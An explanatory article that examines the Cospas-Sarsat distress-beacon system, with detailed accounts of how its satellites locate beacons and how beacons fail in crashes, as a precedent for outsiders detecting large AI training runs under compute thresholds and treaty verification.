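# Cospas-Sarsat as a precedent for detecting large AI training runs

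## Distress beacons, training runs and detection by outsiders

Cospas-Sarsat is an international satellite system that picks up emergency radio beacons anywhere on Earth and gives rescue services their position. The beacons broadcast a coded distress message at 406 megahertz. Ships and aircraft carry them, as do hikers and others who travel beyond mobile phone coverage. According to *Our Joint Partnership with Cospas-Sarsat*, a guide from the US agency NOAA, a satellite relays a beacon's signal to a ground station, which calculates the beacon's position, and a control centre sends that position to the nearest rescue coordination centre. Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States founded the system during the Cold War, and it now has 45 participants. By the secretariat's own count (Cospas-Sarsat, 2026), about 3.35 million beacons were in service at the end of 2024, and alerts from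 them that year helped rescuers save 3,211 people. The total saved since 1982 is at least 67,000.

Most distress beacons can work out their own coordinates and send them to the satellites. The secretariat estimates that more than 80% contain a receiver for GPS or a similar service. Cospas-Sarsat also computes a position independently, from the timing and frequency of the radio signal, so rescuers can find a beacon that reports no coordinates. However, the system still depends on the user for a signal, and it cannot detect a beacon that is switched off.

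The companies that build the most capable AI models train them on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some governments and researchers want outsiders to be able to tell when and where such a training run is under way. Cospas-Sarsat is an appealing precedent because rival powers built it together and it finds small objects across the whole planet. Whether it fits depends on what detectable signals a training run gives off and whether the people running it mind being found.

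### What a large training run is

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Training is the computation that sets them. The computer takes a passage of text, predicts the next word using the current parameters, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages, called fine-tuning or post-training, adjust the same parameters on narrower tasks.

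Almost all of this is multiplication and addition. Each such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP is the standard measure of a training run's size. According to Bhatia (2026), *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, OpenAI's GPT-1 took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2018, and its GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ in 2023, more than a million times as many. The highest published estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That estimate comes from Our World in Data, which draws on a database kept by the nonprofit Epoch AI. Among the models that Epoch AI classes as notable, training computation has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

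These numbers are uncertain because developers often do not publish the total, and Epoch AI then has to estimate it. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the preferred method is to count operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. Failing that, analysts multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, which means guessing how busy the chips were, or they compare the model's test scores with those of models whose size they know. Epoch AI gives each estimate an error range, which is a factor of 3 either way for the most reliable, 10 for the middle grade and about 31 for the most speculative. A middle-grade estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ is therefore compatible with anything from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶.

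About half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so the largest recorded run may well not be the largest that has taken place. Estimating compute from test scores also requires a model that outsiders can test. Epoch AI used this method to look for Chinese models above 10²⁵ FLOP, starting from public leaderboards, which don't include models that their owners never release.

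### What a run needs physically

The arithmetic happens on AI chips, processors that carry out very many multiplications at once. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. Analysts convert mixed collections of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while H100-equivalents measure how fast chips can do it.

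Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so it is reasonable to assume that they average 40% of peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day and need two months to repeat the training of GPT-4. They would draw about 10 megawatts, according to the conversion used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

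GPT-6 Astra needed far more. 许 reports in *黄仁勋：AGI已到来！OpenAI Astra背后是英伟达，40万张GPU即将上线* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the number at 100,000 or more of the company's newer Grace Blackwell chips. Each of these chips does the work of about two and a half H100s. If 100,000 of them did all the training at 40% of peak, it would have taken about three and a half months. Nvidia packs the chips 72 to a rack, and a rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so the computers alone would have needed close to 170 megawatts.

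Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Large AI sites therefore have rows of chillers or cooling towers as well as heavy power connections. Unintended physical traces like these are called an activity's signature. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks these sites through satellite images and building permits, and compares the power use of the largest with that of small cities. Builders can take a site from empty land to operation in under two years. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity about every seven.

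Finding a site does not establish that a training run is happening there. The same chips can train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next, and a big site can do several things at once. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs each month, and projected more than 225 a month for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin by the end of 2027. At that rate, a run that led the world in 2023 would take the site a few hours.

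Two other things make training runs hard to count. The usual figure for training computation covers only the final run and leaves out earlier experiments, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* points out. GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5, although its final run was smaller. A run can also be spread across clusters in different places. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. If developers stop lengthening runs, spreading them across clusters is one way to keep increasing computation.

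### Why outsiders would look, and where the legal lines are

An outsider here is anyone who does not control the computers, such as a regulator, a treaty inspectorate, a rival government or an independent researcher. Regulators have the simplest reason to detect large training runs, because if a law applies only to models above a certain size, someone has to know which models those are.

Detecting large training runs matters more if a treaty limits them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can trust others to do the same, because they could fall behind. An agreement would therefore need a way to verify that all parties comply, even if one is determined to hide its activities. Baker and colleagues focus on the use of thousands of AI chips over several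 months, a scale that includes frontier models but excludes smaller activities. Even without a treaty, rivals have reason to watch each other. Intelligence agencies can do this without anyone's consent, but other countries then have trouble checking the agencies' findings.

Laws and treaty proposals mostly use compute thresholds, which are amounts of computation, measured in FLOP, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models above 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million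 must publish a safety framework. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster able to exceed 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Treaty proposals vary more widely. A 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and supervise every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a cap a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, with a separate limit on computing speed. The difference matters a good deal for detection, as the running times below suggest.

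| Training computation | Where the figure comes from | Time on 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 1 month |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 9½ months |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Estimate for GPT-6 Astra | 7½ years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre's cap | 8 years |

Breaking Aguirre's cap in a reasonable time takes one of the largest data centres on Earth. A mid-sized data centre could break the 10²⁴ limit in a few days, and a much smaller one could do it with more time. Even 16 H100s would reach it in about five years, which helps to explain why Scher and colleagues set their cluster threshold so low.

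The number of models above a given computation threshold also changes quickly. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected about 30 by early 2027. The European and Californian laws both rely on the developer, who knows how much computation went into the model and has a legal duty to act on that total. Neither law gives outsiders a way to measure it.

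### Who wants to be found

Engineers who build detection systems distinguish between cooperative emitters and non-cooperative targets. A cooperative emitter sends a signal so that the system looking for it can receive and recognise it. A non-cooperative target sends no such signal or tries to avoid detection, so a monitor has to infer its presence from other evidence, as a householder infers a mouse from its droppings. An activated 406 MHz beacon is a cooperative emitter by design. A training run is not one by default, but its developer could choose to make it one.

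A second pair of terms comes from nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors check a state's declaration for correctness (whether what it declared is true) and completeness (whether it declared everything it should have). They can start from the declaration when checking correctness, but they have no such document for what a state left out. Through the 1980s the agency's inspectors confirmed Iraq's declared nuclear material, but they learned the extent of its undeclared enrichment programme only after the 1991 war.

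Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules in much the same way. One task is to confirm that declared computing, the use that an operator has reported, happened as described and followed the rules. The other is to establish that no undeclared use exists, which means accounting for everything that known data centres do and making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could do the forbidden work instead.

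Views on how outsiders could detect large training runs fall broadly into three camps. Researchers who work on security features for AI chips, among them Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, want the hardware to produce evidence of where it is or what it is doing, which would make a training run something like a cooperative emitter. Analysts who work from satellite images, permits and power use, as Epoch AI does for research purposes, assume that the largest runs need sites too big and too hot to hide, whatever their owners declare. Sceptics such as Koopmanschap and Barten, who write for the Existential Risk Observatory, expect that hidden capacity will become impossible to rule out as dangerous models need less computation to train.

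Few people hold any of these positions in pure form. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about controlling chips that inspectors already know about and tracking new ones as they leave the factory. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident that others were complying, but only by combining chip features, external monitoring devices and human sources, and only after research that is still unfinished. They treat satellite images as a supplement.

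## How Cospas-Sarsat detects and locates a beacon

A distress beacon is a cooperative emitter, so it is easy to detect. Locating it is harder, especially when it sends no coordinates. Cospas-Sarsat's *Handbook on Distress Alert Messages for Rescue Coordination Centres* (2023) gives a sample alert, dated 8 January 2017, for a personal beacon with a New Zealand country code that sent no coordinates. A low-orbiting satellite received its signal at 03:54 UTC, and a ground station calculated two possible positions. One was in the north-west of New Zealand's South Island, with a probability of 79%. The other was in the ocean south of Australia, about 3,000 kilometres away, with a probability of 21%. Such a pair of positions is normal and results from the form of the beacon's signal and the motion of the satellite.

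### The beacon's signal

Beacons differ mainly in how they switch on. A crash sensor activates most aircraft beacons, contact with water activates many ship beacons, and a personal beacon must be switched on by hand. Once on, nearly all beacons transmit in the same pattern. A first-generation beacon, the standard design until now, sends a half-second burst about 50 seconds after activation and another about every 50 seconds until the battery runs out, which must take at least 24 hours. It transmits at about 5 watts, roughly the power of a handheld two-way radio. The beacon sends some 1,700 bursts a day but is silent 99% of the time. The exception is a newer type for airliners, which transmits every five seconds at first so that rescuers can follow an aircraft that is still in the air.

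Cospas-Sarsat's beacon specification (2021) requires the gap between bursts to vary randomly from 47.5 to 52.5 seconds. Many beacons share a frequency channel, so two bursts sometimes overlap and spoil each other. The random gaps soon separate the two beacons' bursts, which would overlap every time if both beacons transmitted at the same fixed interval.

Each burst begins with 0.16 seconds of plain radio wave, which gives the receiver time to lock on. A digital message of 112 or 144 bits follows, at 400 bits a second:

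- The first 24 bits are a fixed pattern that marks the start of a message.
- The next 61 bits contain the beacon's identity and country code, and in some formats a rough position.
- Another 21 check bits allow the ground station to correct up to three wrong bits in this part of the message.
- The rest depends on the format. Long messages use it to give a more precise position, with check bits of its own.

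Each beacon's identity is a unique string of 15 characters, such as C00F429578002C1 in the New Zealand example. If the owner has registered the beacon, a rescue centre can use the string to look up a name, a vessel or aircraft, and someone to telephone.

The specification sets much tighter limits on how steady a beacon's frequency must be than on how accurate it must be. Beacons transmit between 406.0 and 406.1 MHz, a band that international rules reserve for distress signals. A new beacon can be a kilohertz away from its assigned channel, and it can drift as far as five kilohertz from it over five years. Within a single burst, however, the frequency must hold steady to about 0.8 hertz over a tenth of a second, and once the beacon has warmed up, its average drift must normally stay below about 0.4 hertz a minute. Steadiness matters more because one of the two location methods works even if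 a beacon transmits on slightly the wrong frequency, but not if the frequency changes unpredictably.

### Relay satellites and ground stations

Cospas-Sarsat puts its receivers on satellites that governments launch for other purposes, mostly weather observation and navigation. The basic equipment is a repeater, which receives everything in the 406 MHz band and retransmits it at about 1,544 MHz without decoding it. A ground station, which Cospas-Sarsat calls a local user terminal, extracts the message, measures the burst's arrival time and frequency, and calculates a position if it can.

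A repeater is useful only when the satellite has the beacon and a ground station in view at the same time. Satellites in low orbit often do not, because each covers only about 6% of the Earth's surface at any moment, so they also carry a processor that records the message, frequency and time of each burst and replays the recording as the satellite flies on. The memory holds about 18 hours of data (Cospas-Sarsat 2025, C/S G.003), which is ample time to reach a ground station. A beacon in the middle of the Southern Ocean can therefore still raise an alert, after a delay.

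The system uses three groups of satellites. The numbers of satellites in operation come from the secretariat's May 2026 status paper, and the areas in view come from C/S G.003.

| Orbit | Altitude | Satellites in operation | Radius of the area in view | How the ground station finds the beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700–1,000 km | 3 | 3,000 km | Change in frequency as one satellite passes |
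| Medium | 19,000–24,000 km | About 50 | 8,000 km | Differences in arrival time and frequency between satellites |
| Geostationary | 36,000 km | 11 | 9,000 km | It can't, unless the beacon sends its position |

Cospas-Sarsat was originally designed around low-orbit satellites, which are now the weakest part of the system. According to the Cospas-Sarsat handbook, the low-orbit group should have at least four satellites. Jin (2026) reports in *После отключения американских спутников российская система «Луч» передала втрое больше сообщений* that the group fell below that number after three ageing American weather satellites, NOAA-15, NOAA-18 and NOAA-19, left service. Replacements depend on what weather agencies launch. Two Russian weather satellites, Meteor-M N2-3 and Meteor-M N2-4, had passed the entry tests by November 2025, according to Interfax (2025). Cospas-Sarsat expects to phase out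 the low-orbit group eventually and rely on the other two groups.

The system's growth is in medium orbit, where its receivers fly on American GPS, European Galileo, Russian Glonass and Chinese BeiDou navigation satellites. Each satellite has more than a third of the Earth in view, and together they cover nearly all of it continuously. By April 2026 this group had 38 ground stations, and the participating states planned at least eight more by the end of 2027.

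### Locating a beacon from one passing satellite

A satellite receives a beacon's signal at a higher frequency as it approaches and a lower one as it moves away, just as an ambulance's siren drops in pitch as it passes. This is the Doppler effect. According to NOAA's *Search and Rescue Satellites*, the low satellites fly at an altitude of about 850 kilometres and circle the Earth every 102 minutes, which works out at about 7.4 kilometres a second. At that speed, the signal arrives up to about 9 kilohertz above the transmitted frequency as the satellite comes over the horizon, and up to about 9 kilohertz below it as the satellite leaves.

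The received frequency falls throughout the pass. It falls slowly at first, fastest when the satellite is closest to the beacon, and slowly again afterwards. The shape of this curve is easy to derive for a satellite that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Let *d* be the distance between satellite and beacon at closest approach, *v* the satellite's speed, and *t* the time since closest approach. The satellite has then moved *v t* along its track, so by Pythagoras its distance from the beacon is

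r = √(d² + v² t²)

This distance grows at a rate of v² t / r. To get the change in frequency, multiply that rate by the transmitted frequency *f* and divide by the speed of light *c*. The change is downwards when the distance is growing, hence the minus sign:

shift = − f v² t / (c r)

At closest approach *t* is zero, so the shift is zero as well. Close to that moment *r* is almost the same as *d*, and the frequency falls at a nearly constant rate:

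slope = f v² / (c d)

The slope is steeper when the satellite passes closer to the beacon. For a frequency of 406 MHz and a speed of 7.4 kilometres a second, the received frequency falls by about 74 hertz each second when *d* is 1,000 kilometres, and by about 37 hertz each second when *d* is 2,000 kilometres. The curve of a real orbit around the Earth lowers these slopes to about 65 and 32 hertz a second. Ground stations apply the same principle using the satellite's exact orbit.

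The ground station gets the beacon's position from two features of the curve. The satellite is closest to the beacon when the shift is zero, which is where the curve is steepest. The station knows where the satellite was at that time, so the beacon must lie on a line that crosses the satellite's track there at right angles. The steepness of the curve then gives the distance *d*, which depends on both the satellite's altitude and how far the beacon is to one side of the track. With the satellite at 850 kilometres, the beacon is about 500 kilometres to one side of the track on the ground if *d* is 1,000 kilometres, and about 1,700 kilometres if *d* is 2,000 kilometres.

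The ground station fits the whole Doppler curve to find both the beacon's position and its true transmission frequency, which is not known exactly in advance. If the station instead took the moment of closest approach to be when the received frequency equalled the official one, a beacon one kilohertz off its channel would shift that moment by about 13 seconds and the calculated position by nearly 90 kilometres along the track.

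The three unknowns are thus the true frequency, the moment of closest approach and the distance. This is why, as NOAA notes, a Doppler position needs at least three bursts. A satellite that passes straight overhead has the beacon in view for about 15 minutes, long enough for about 18 bursts. A pass near the horizon is much shorter and may not yield a position.

This is also why the beacon's frequency must be so steady. A beacon that drifts by 0.4 hertz a minute adds less than 0.01 hertz a second to the slope, which hardly matters next to 74 hertz a second. If the frequency jumped by tens of hertz between bursts, the station could not tell those jumps from the effect of the satellite's motion.

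### Which side of the track

The curve shows how far the beacon is from the satellite's track but not on which side. A beacon 500 kilometres west of the track produces almost the same curve as one 500 kilometres east of it. The ground station therefore calculates two positions, A and B, at equal distances from the satellite at closest approach, one of which is the beacon's position and the other its mirror image.

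The two curves differ slightly because the Earth turns. At the latitude of New Zealand, the ground moves east at about 350 metres a second, nearly 5% of the satellite's speed. This carries a beacon on one side of the track towards the satellite's path and a beacon on the other side away from it. The station uses the small difference between the curves to give each position a probability, which in the sample alert was 79% for New Zealand and 21% for the other position.

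A second satellite pass usually shows which of the two positions is the true one. The Earth turns about 25 degrees during one orbit, so the same satellite's next track lies well to the west and produces a new pair of positions. The true position stays in the same place, while the mirror image moves with the track. If the two tracks are nearly the same, both new positions can match the old pair, and Cospas-Sarsat then treats the position as unresolved.

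A single low-orbit satellite needs about 12 hours to cover the whole Earth, and only three are in operation, so a rescue service might have to wait an hour or more for another pass to give a better position. It could instead start by searching the more likely of the two possible positions.

### Locating a beacon from several satellites at once

Satellites in medium orbit are too far away to locate a beacon quickly by Doppler shift. At 20,000 kilometres and a speed of just under 4 kilometres a second, the formula gives a slope of at most 1 hertz a second. But several of them receive the same burst, and each relays it to the ground, where a station with at least four antennas points each one at a different satellite.

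Every copy of the burst left the beacon at the same moment, but the copies arrived at different times because they travelled different distances. Using the satellites' known positions, the station subtracts the time each copy took to come down from its satellite. The result is the unknown transmission time plus the travel time from beacon to satellite. Subtracting one satellite's result from another's cancels the transmission time, which is the same for both.

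A radio signal travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a burst reaches satellite A 10 milliseconds later than satellite B, the beacon is 3,000 kilometres further from A than from B. The points on the Earth's surface with this difference in distance form a curve. A third satellite gives another curve, and the beacon is where the two cross. With a fourth satellite, the station can also calculate altitude.

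The station also compares frequencies. Each satellite moves in a different direction relative to the beacon, so the same burst arrives at a slightly different frequency through each one. At 406 MHz, a difference of one hertz corresponds to about 0.74 metres a second of speed along the line between beacon and satellite. The station doesn't know the beacon's exact frequency, but it doesn't need to, because it uses only the differences, as it does with the arrival times. Engineers call a position calculated from these differences a difference-of-arrival position.

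This method requires the station to time the shape of the signal far more precisely than reading the message requires. Each bit of a first-generation message lasts 2.5 milliseconds, in which light travels 750 kilometres. An error of 5 kilometres in path length corresponds to a timing error of about 17 microseconds, less than a hundredth of a bit.

Cospas-Sarsat estimates that, as of June 2025, the system had at least a 90% chance of using a single burst to locate a beacon anywhere. If the first burst doesn't produce a location, another follows within a minute, and the station can combine several bursts to improve the position. The station also gives each position an expected accuracy, which is the radius of a circle that should contain the beacon 95% of the time.

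A moving beacon is harder to locate because its own speed alters the frequencies the satellites receive. The effect is small for a drifting boat. For beacons on aircraft in flight, Cospas-Sarsat forwards difference-of-arrival positions only from ground stations that have passed a separate test for fast-moving beacons. The position of these aircraft comes mainly from the satellite-navigation receiver in the beacon.

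### Why geostationary satellites cannot do the same

A geostationary satellite circles the Earth once a day above the equator, so it stays over the same spot. Because it doesn't move towards or away from a beacon on the ground, the frequency it receives has no Doppler curve. Its ground station uses a fixed antenna pointed at that one satellite, so it has no other copies of the burst with which to compare arrival times. The station can only read the message, and the alert gives a position as well as an identity only if the message includes coordinates.

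The distance also weakens the signal. Radio signals spread out as they travel, so a signal that reaches a geostationary satellite 36,000 kilometres up is about 1,800 times weaker than one that reaches a low satellite directly overhead. A geostationary ground station may therefore have to add together two or more successive bursts to read a message. Geostationary satellites also do not cover the polar regions, because their view from above the equator ends at about 70 to 75 degrees north and south.

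Geostationary satellites are still useful because they watch the same area all the time. Even if a beacon's message contains no coordinates, a rescue centre can use the beacon's identity to find out which vessel is in trouble and whom to telephone. Rescuers can then ask where the vessel was going and get ready while a low- or medium-orbit satellite provides the position. This was a bigger advantage before the medium-orbit satellites arrived, when the only independent positions came from low-orbit satellites that might take hours to pass over.

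### From the ground station to the rescue centre

A ground station sends its results to a mission control centre run by a participating country. According to NOAA's *Cospas-Sarsat System Overview*, the control centre automatically matches and merges messages about the same beacon, sorts them by location and forwards them to the right search and rescue authority. Normally, no person has to make a decision about an alert until it reaches the rescue coordination centre, where staff investigate it and decide whether to send help.

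Alerts often have to cross borders. Cospas-Sarsat divides the world into six regions, and one control centre in each region exchanges data with its counterparts in the others. In the handbook's example, a Norwegian control centre sends an alert for Algeria through the French, Spanish and Algerian control centres, in that order, to the Algerian rescue centre. An alert without a position goes to the country whose code is in the beacon's message.

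Control centres forward alerts before the beacon's position is certain. If the first message has no position, the centre forwards it and sends the position later. If a low-orbit satellite has produced two possible positions in different countries' search areas, both countries receive both positions. In one of the handbook's examples, a ship's beacon from New Zealand produces one position in New Zealand's area and another in Fiji's. When further data confirm the New Zealand position, Fiji's rescue centre also receives the confirmation, so it knows the beacon is not in its area.

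A position is confirmed when two positions from independent sources lie within 20 kilometres of each other. A Doppler position can confirm a difference-of-arrival position, and either can confirm the coordinates that the beacon sends. Two Doppler positions can confirm each other if they come from different satellites or from passes at least 20 minutes apart. Two sets of coordinates from the same beacon never count as independent, because they come from the same receiver and could repeat the same error. When the beacon's coordinates and the computed position disagree by more than 20 kilometres, the control centre can send an alert that marks the conflict.

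This lets the system check what the beacon reports against its own measurement. Confirmation shows only that two sources roughly agree, and Cospas-Sarsat warns rescue centres not to assume that any particular position in a confirmed alert is the beacon's actual position. Since 2023, alert messages have used "MCC reference position" instead of "confirmed position", a term rescue centres could take to mean the best position available.

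The standard is that an alert should reach the responsible rescue centre within 15 minutes of the first reception of the signal. Computing and forwarding an alert from a medium-orbit or geostationary satellite normally takes less than that. With a low-orbit satellite, the ground station can't calculate a position until the pass is over, but the message then usually reaches the rescue centre in less than a minute.

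Some beacons can also receive a reply. Once a control centre has confirmed the position, Europe's Galileo satellites send an acknowledgement to the beacon. The whole exchange should take no more than 30 minutes. The acknowledgement shows the user that the system has located the beacon, but it does not mean that a rescue centre has read the alert or sent anyone.

Rescuers near the beacon usually need a different signal to find it. Most first-generation beacons also transmit an almost continuous signal at 121.5 MHz, which search teams follow with a direction finder. Satellites used to relay distress signals on that frequency too, but Cospas-Sarsat stopped processing them in February 2009, according to *Key milestones*, a history by the French space agency CNES.

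### How accurate the positions are

Cospas-Sarsat reports that more than 95% of its Doppler positions, and more than 98% of its difference-of-arrival positions for first-generation beacons, are within 5 kilometres of the beacon. These figures come from the organisation that runs the system, but control centres can check accuracy by comparing the calculated positions of reference beacons with their known locations. A beacon on a rolling life raft is probably harder to locate than a reference beacon, so the figures may somewhat overstate accuracy in real rescues.

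Most beacons have their own satellite-navigation receiver, which gives far more accurate coordinates, usually to within 60 metres. A 60-metre radius covers about one hectare, compared with nearly 8,000 hectares for a 5-kilometre radius. For most alerts, the position the beacon reports is therefore the better guide to where to look, provided it is correct.

The coordinates a beacon sends may also be out of date. Models that Cospas-Sarsat has approved since 2022 must update their coordinates at least every 15 minutes. Models approved from 2014 to 2022 have up to 30 minutes, and older models have no limit. A boat that drifts at one metre a second moves 900 metres in 15 minutes. If a beacon's receiver cannot pick up enough navigation satellites to get a position, the beacon sends a default value that means "no position". The independent methods are then the only source of a position, as they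 are for beacons without a navigation receiver.

The number of beacons is growing quickly, by about 12% in 2024. All of them share a band 0.1 MHz wide, which is one reason Cospas-Sarsat has developed a second generation of beacons.

### Second-generation beacons

Second-generation beacons spread each burst across the whole 406 MHz band instead of using one narrow channel, so interference at one frequency does less damage. A wider signal also changes faster, so a receiver can time its arrival more precisely. The system is designed to locate a beacon to within 5 kilometres from a single burst, the same as for the first generation, and to within 100 metres within ten minutes. To reach 100 metres, the ground station has to measure differences in the signal's travel time to a fraction of a microsecond.

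The message is also longer, at 250 bits. It has room for coordinates precise to about 10 metres, and it includes the time the beacon last updated them, so a rescue centre can tell how old the position is. To save the battery, these beacons transmit less often the longer they have been on. They can also send a cancellation message if someone switches one on by mistake.

Most of this was not yet in full operation in 2026. The airliner version, which tracks aircraft in flight, has been fully operational since January 2024. In May 2026, the Cospas-Sarsat secretariat expected to declare initial operation for other second-generation beacons within the year, once enough ground stations could process the new signal. Russia had already adapted the stations that work with its Luch relay satellites and planned to add them to the system in 2026. Since 2023, the International Telecommunication Union,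 the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, has recommended that ship beacons follow either the first- or the second-generation specification, with no preference between them (ITU, 2023), so both will be in service for some time.

The medium-orbit satellites have been slow to reach full service. They began early operation in December 2016 and initial operation in April 2023, and the secretariat expected to declare full operation in 2026. That September, the Civil Aviation Directorate of Serbia's *Global Search and Rescue Day* (2026) still described them as "nearing the final steps" towards it.

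## What Cospas-Sarsat needs from the beacon and what it misses

Cospas-Sarsat can locate a beacon only if it is transmitting, and in many accidents the beacon never transmits. The system depends on an approved design, an owner who carries and registers the beacon, a working switch, a charged battery and an antenna with a clear view of the sky. A failure in any of these can slow the rescue or prevent an alert.

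### What has to go right

Ground stations look for particular message formats in one narrow band. A beacon of another type may work properly and still go undetected, which is one reason Cospas-Sarsat tests and approves each model. *Emergency Locator Transmitters* (Collins, 2016), by a senior investigator at Canada's Transportation Safety Board, reported that Canada did not yet require aircraft to carry 406 MHz beacons. More than half of the roughly 27,000 Canadian aircraft that needed an emergency transmitter carried one the satellites could not detect.

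Hikers can choose whether to carry a beacon, and aviation rules exempt some aircraft and flights. Australia exempted gliders, balloons, single-seat aircraft and flights within 50 nautical miles of the departure airfield, according to *A review of the effectiveness of emergency locator transmitters in aviation accidents* (2013), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

A beacon on board may also be out of reach. In 2009 a business jet ditched at night near Norfolk Island in the South Pacific, and all six people survived. They had four personal beacons but could not retrieve any before they got out. A geostationary satellite picked up a single burst from the jet's own transmitter, which had no GPS receiver, so the rescue centre could identify the aircraft but not locate it. Rescue boats set off in the wrong direction and changed course after an airport firefighter spotted the survivors.

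The satellites also detect unregistered beacons, but rescuers can do less with those alerts. Owners had registered about 74% of the beacons detected in 2020, according to *Report on COSPAS-SARSAT System Status, Operations and Future Developments* (2021), a paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The share was 81% for ship beacons and 70% for aircraft beacons. For unregistered beacons, the rescue centre had only the identity code.

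Many crash sensors in aircraft beacons (emergency locator transmitters) respond to a jolt in only one direction, so the transmitter must face the right way. In 2001 a light aircraft crashed near Archerfield, Queensland, killing both people aboard. Its transmitter survived intact but had been installed facing the wrong way. It did not activate until the next day, when a truck lowered the wreckage onto a hangar floor and the jolt set it off. After another fatal crash, in 1998, ATSB investigators found the switches correctly set and the antenna cable attached. The transmitter worked when they tested it, and they never learned why it had failed.

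Some transmitters fail because of flat batteries, water or fire. In 1999 a light aircraft hit a ridge in New South Wales, and the fire that followed destroyed its transmitter. No satellite received a signal, and searchers took two days to find the wreck. One of the two people aboard survived the impact but died of burns before help came. If fire or water destroys a beacon in the 50 seconds before its first burst, the satellites receive nothing.

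The antenna is often the weakest part. In 2011 a Cessna broke up in flight over Queensland, and its transmitter switched on but tore loose from the antenna cable. The satellites received signals too brief to calculate a position, and searchers estimated the wreckage's location from mobile phones on board. An air ambulance helicopter that crashed in Ontario in 2013 had lost its external antenna, which slowed the search. Collins cites studies that attribute 80–90% of non-activations to damage. An aircraft that comes to rest upside down can also block its own signal, since the antenna is usually on top.

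### How often aircraft beacons work in real crashes

The ATSB study covered 1,691 Australian accidents from 1993 to 2012 that were violent enough to set off a transmitter. Investigators knew that a transmitter was on board in only 417 of them. About 40% of those transmitters activated. In another 24% of the 417 cases, nobody recorded whether the transmitter activated, so the true figure could be as high as 64%.

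Other studies give a wide range of results. The official report on the missing airliner MH370, the Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team's *Safety Investigation Report* (2018), reviews about 30 years of ICAO accident records. *Effectiveness of Emergency Locator Transmitters (ELT)* (2024), by the United Arab Emirates' Air Accident Investigation Sector, examines that country's own cases and summarises a Canadian defence research study.

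| Accidents | Number with usable data | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1993–2012 | 417 | 40–64% activated | ATSB |
| ICAO records, about 30 years | 114 | 34% activated effectively | Malaysian investigation team |
| Canadian study, 2003–2008 | About 170 | 74% activated | Air Accident Investigation Sector |
| United Arab Emirates, 2010–2023 | 7 | Rescue centre received a signal in 2 | Air Accident Investigation Sector |

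These percentages do not measure quite the same thing, because a transmitter with a broken antenna can activate without any satellite receiving its signal. The studies also cover different mixes of accidents, and the ATSB found lower rates in the most violent ones, such as mid-air collisions and flights into mountainsides. In the Canadian study, only 13% of 1,301 accident reports had enough detail to use, and those may not have been typical.

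Newer transmitters seem to activate more reliably. *Flying*, an American aviation magazine, gives an activation rate of 81–83% for transmitters built to current standards. In the ATSB data, 52% of transmitters were known to have activated in accidents from 2009 onwards, compared with 37% before, but the later group has only 29 accidents. It seems that a serious crash often produces no usable signal, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence that no aircraft has crashed.

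Rescue services often learn of emergencies from sources other than beacons. Of 442 aircraft emergencies that Australia's rescue centre handled between June 1999 and December 2012, a beacon provided the first notice in 68, or about 15%. Another aircraft picked up the signal in slightly more than half of those 68 cases, and satellites picked it up in the rest. Bystanders, other agencies and pilots' radio calls each provided the first notice more often than beacons did. The beacons were still worth having, since 52 lives were saved in those 68 emergencies.

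### The search for flight MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. It disappeared soon after Malaysian air traffic control handed it over to Vietnam. Radar and satellite data later showed that it had turned back across the Malay Peninsula and flown on to the southern Indian Ocean. People have since found debris but not the main wreckage, and investigators could not determine the cause of the disappearance.

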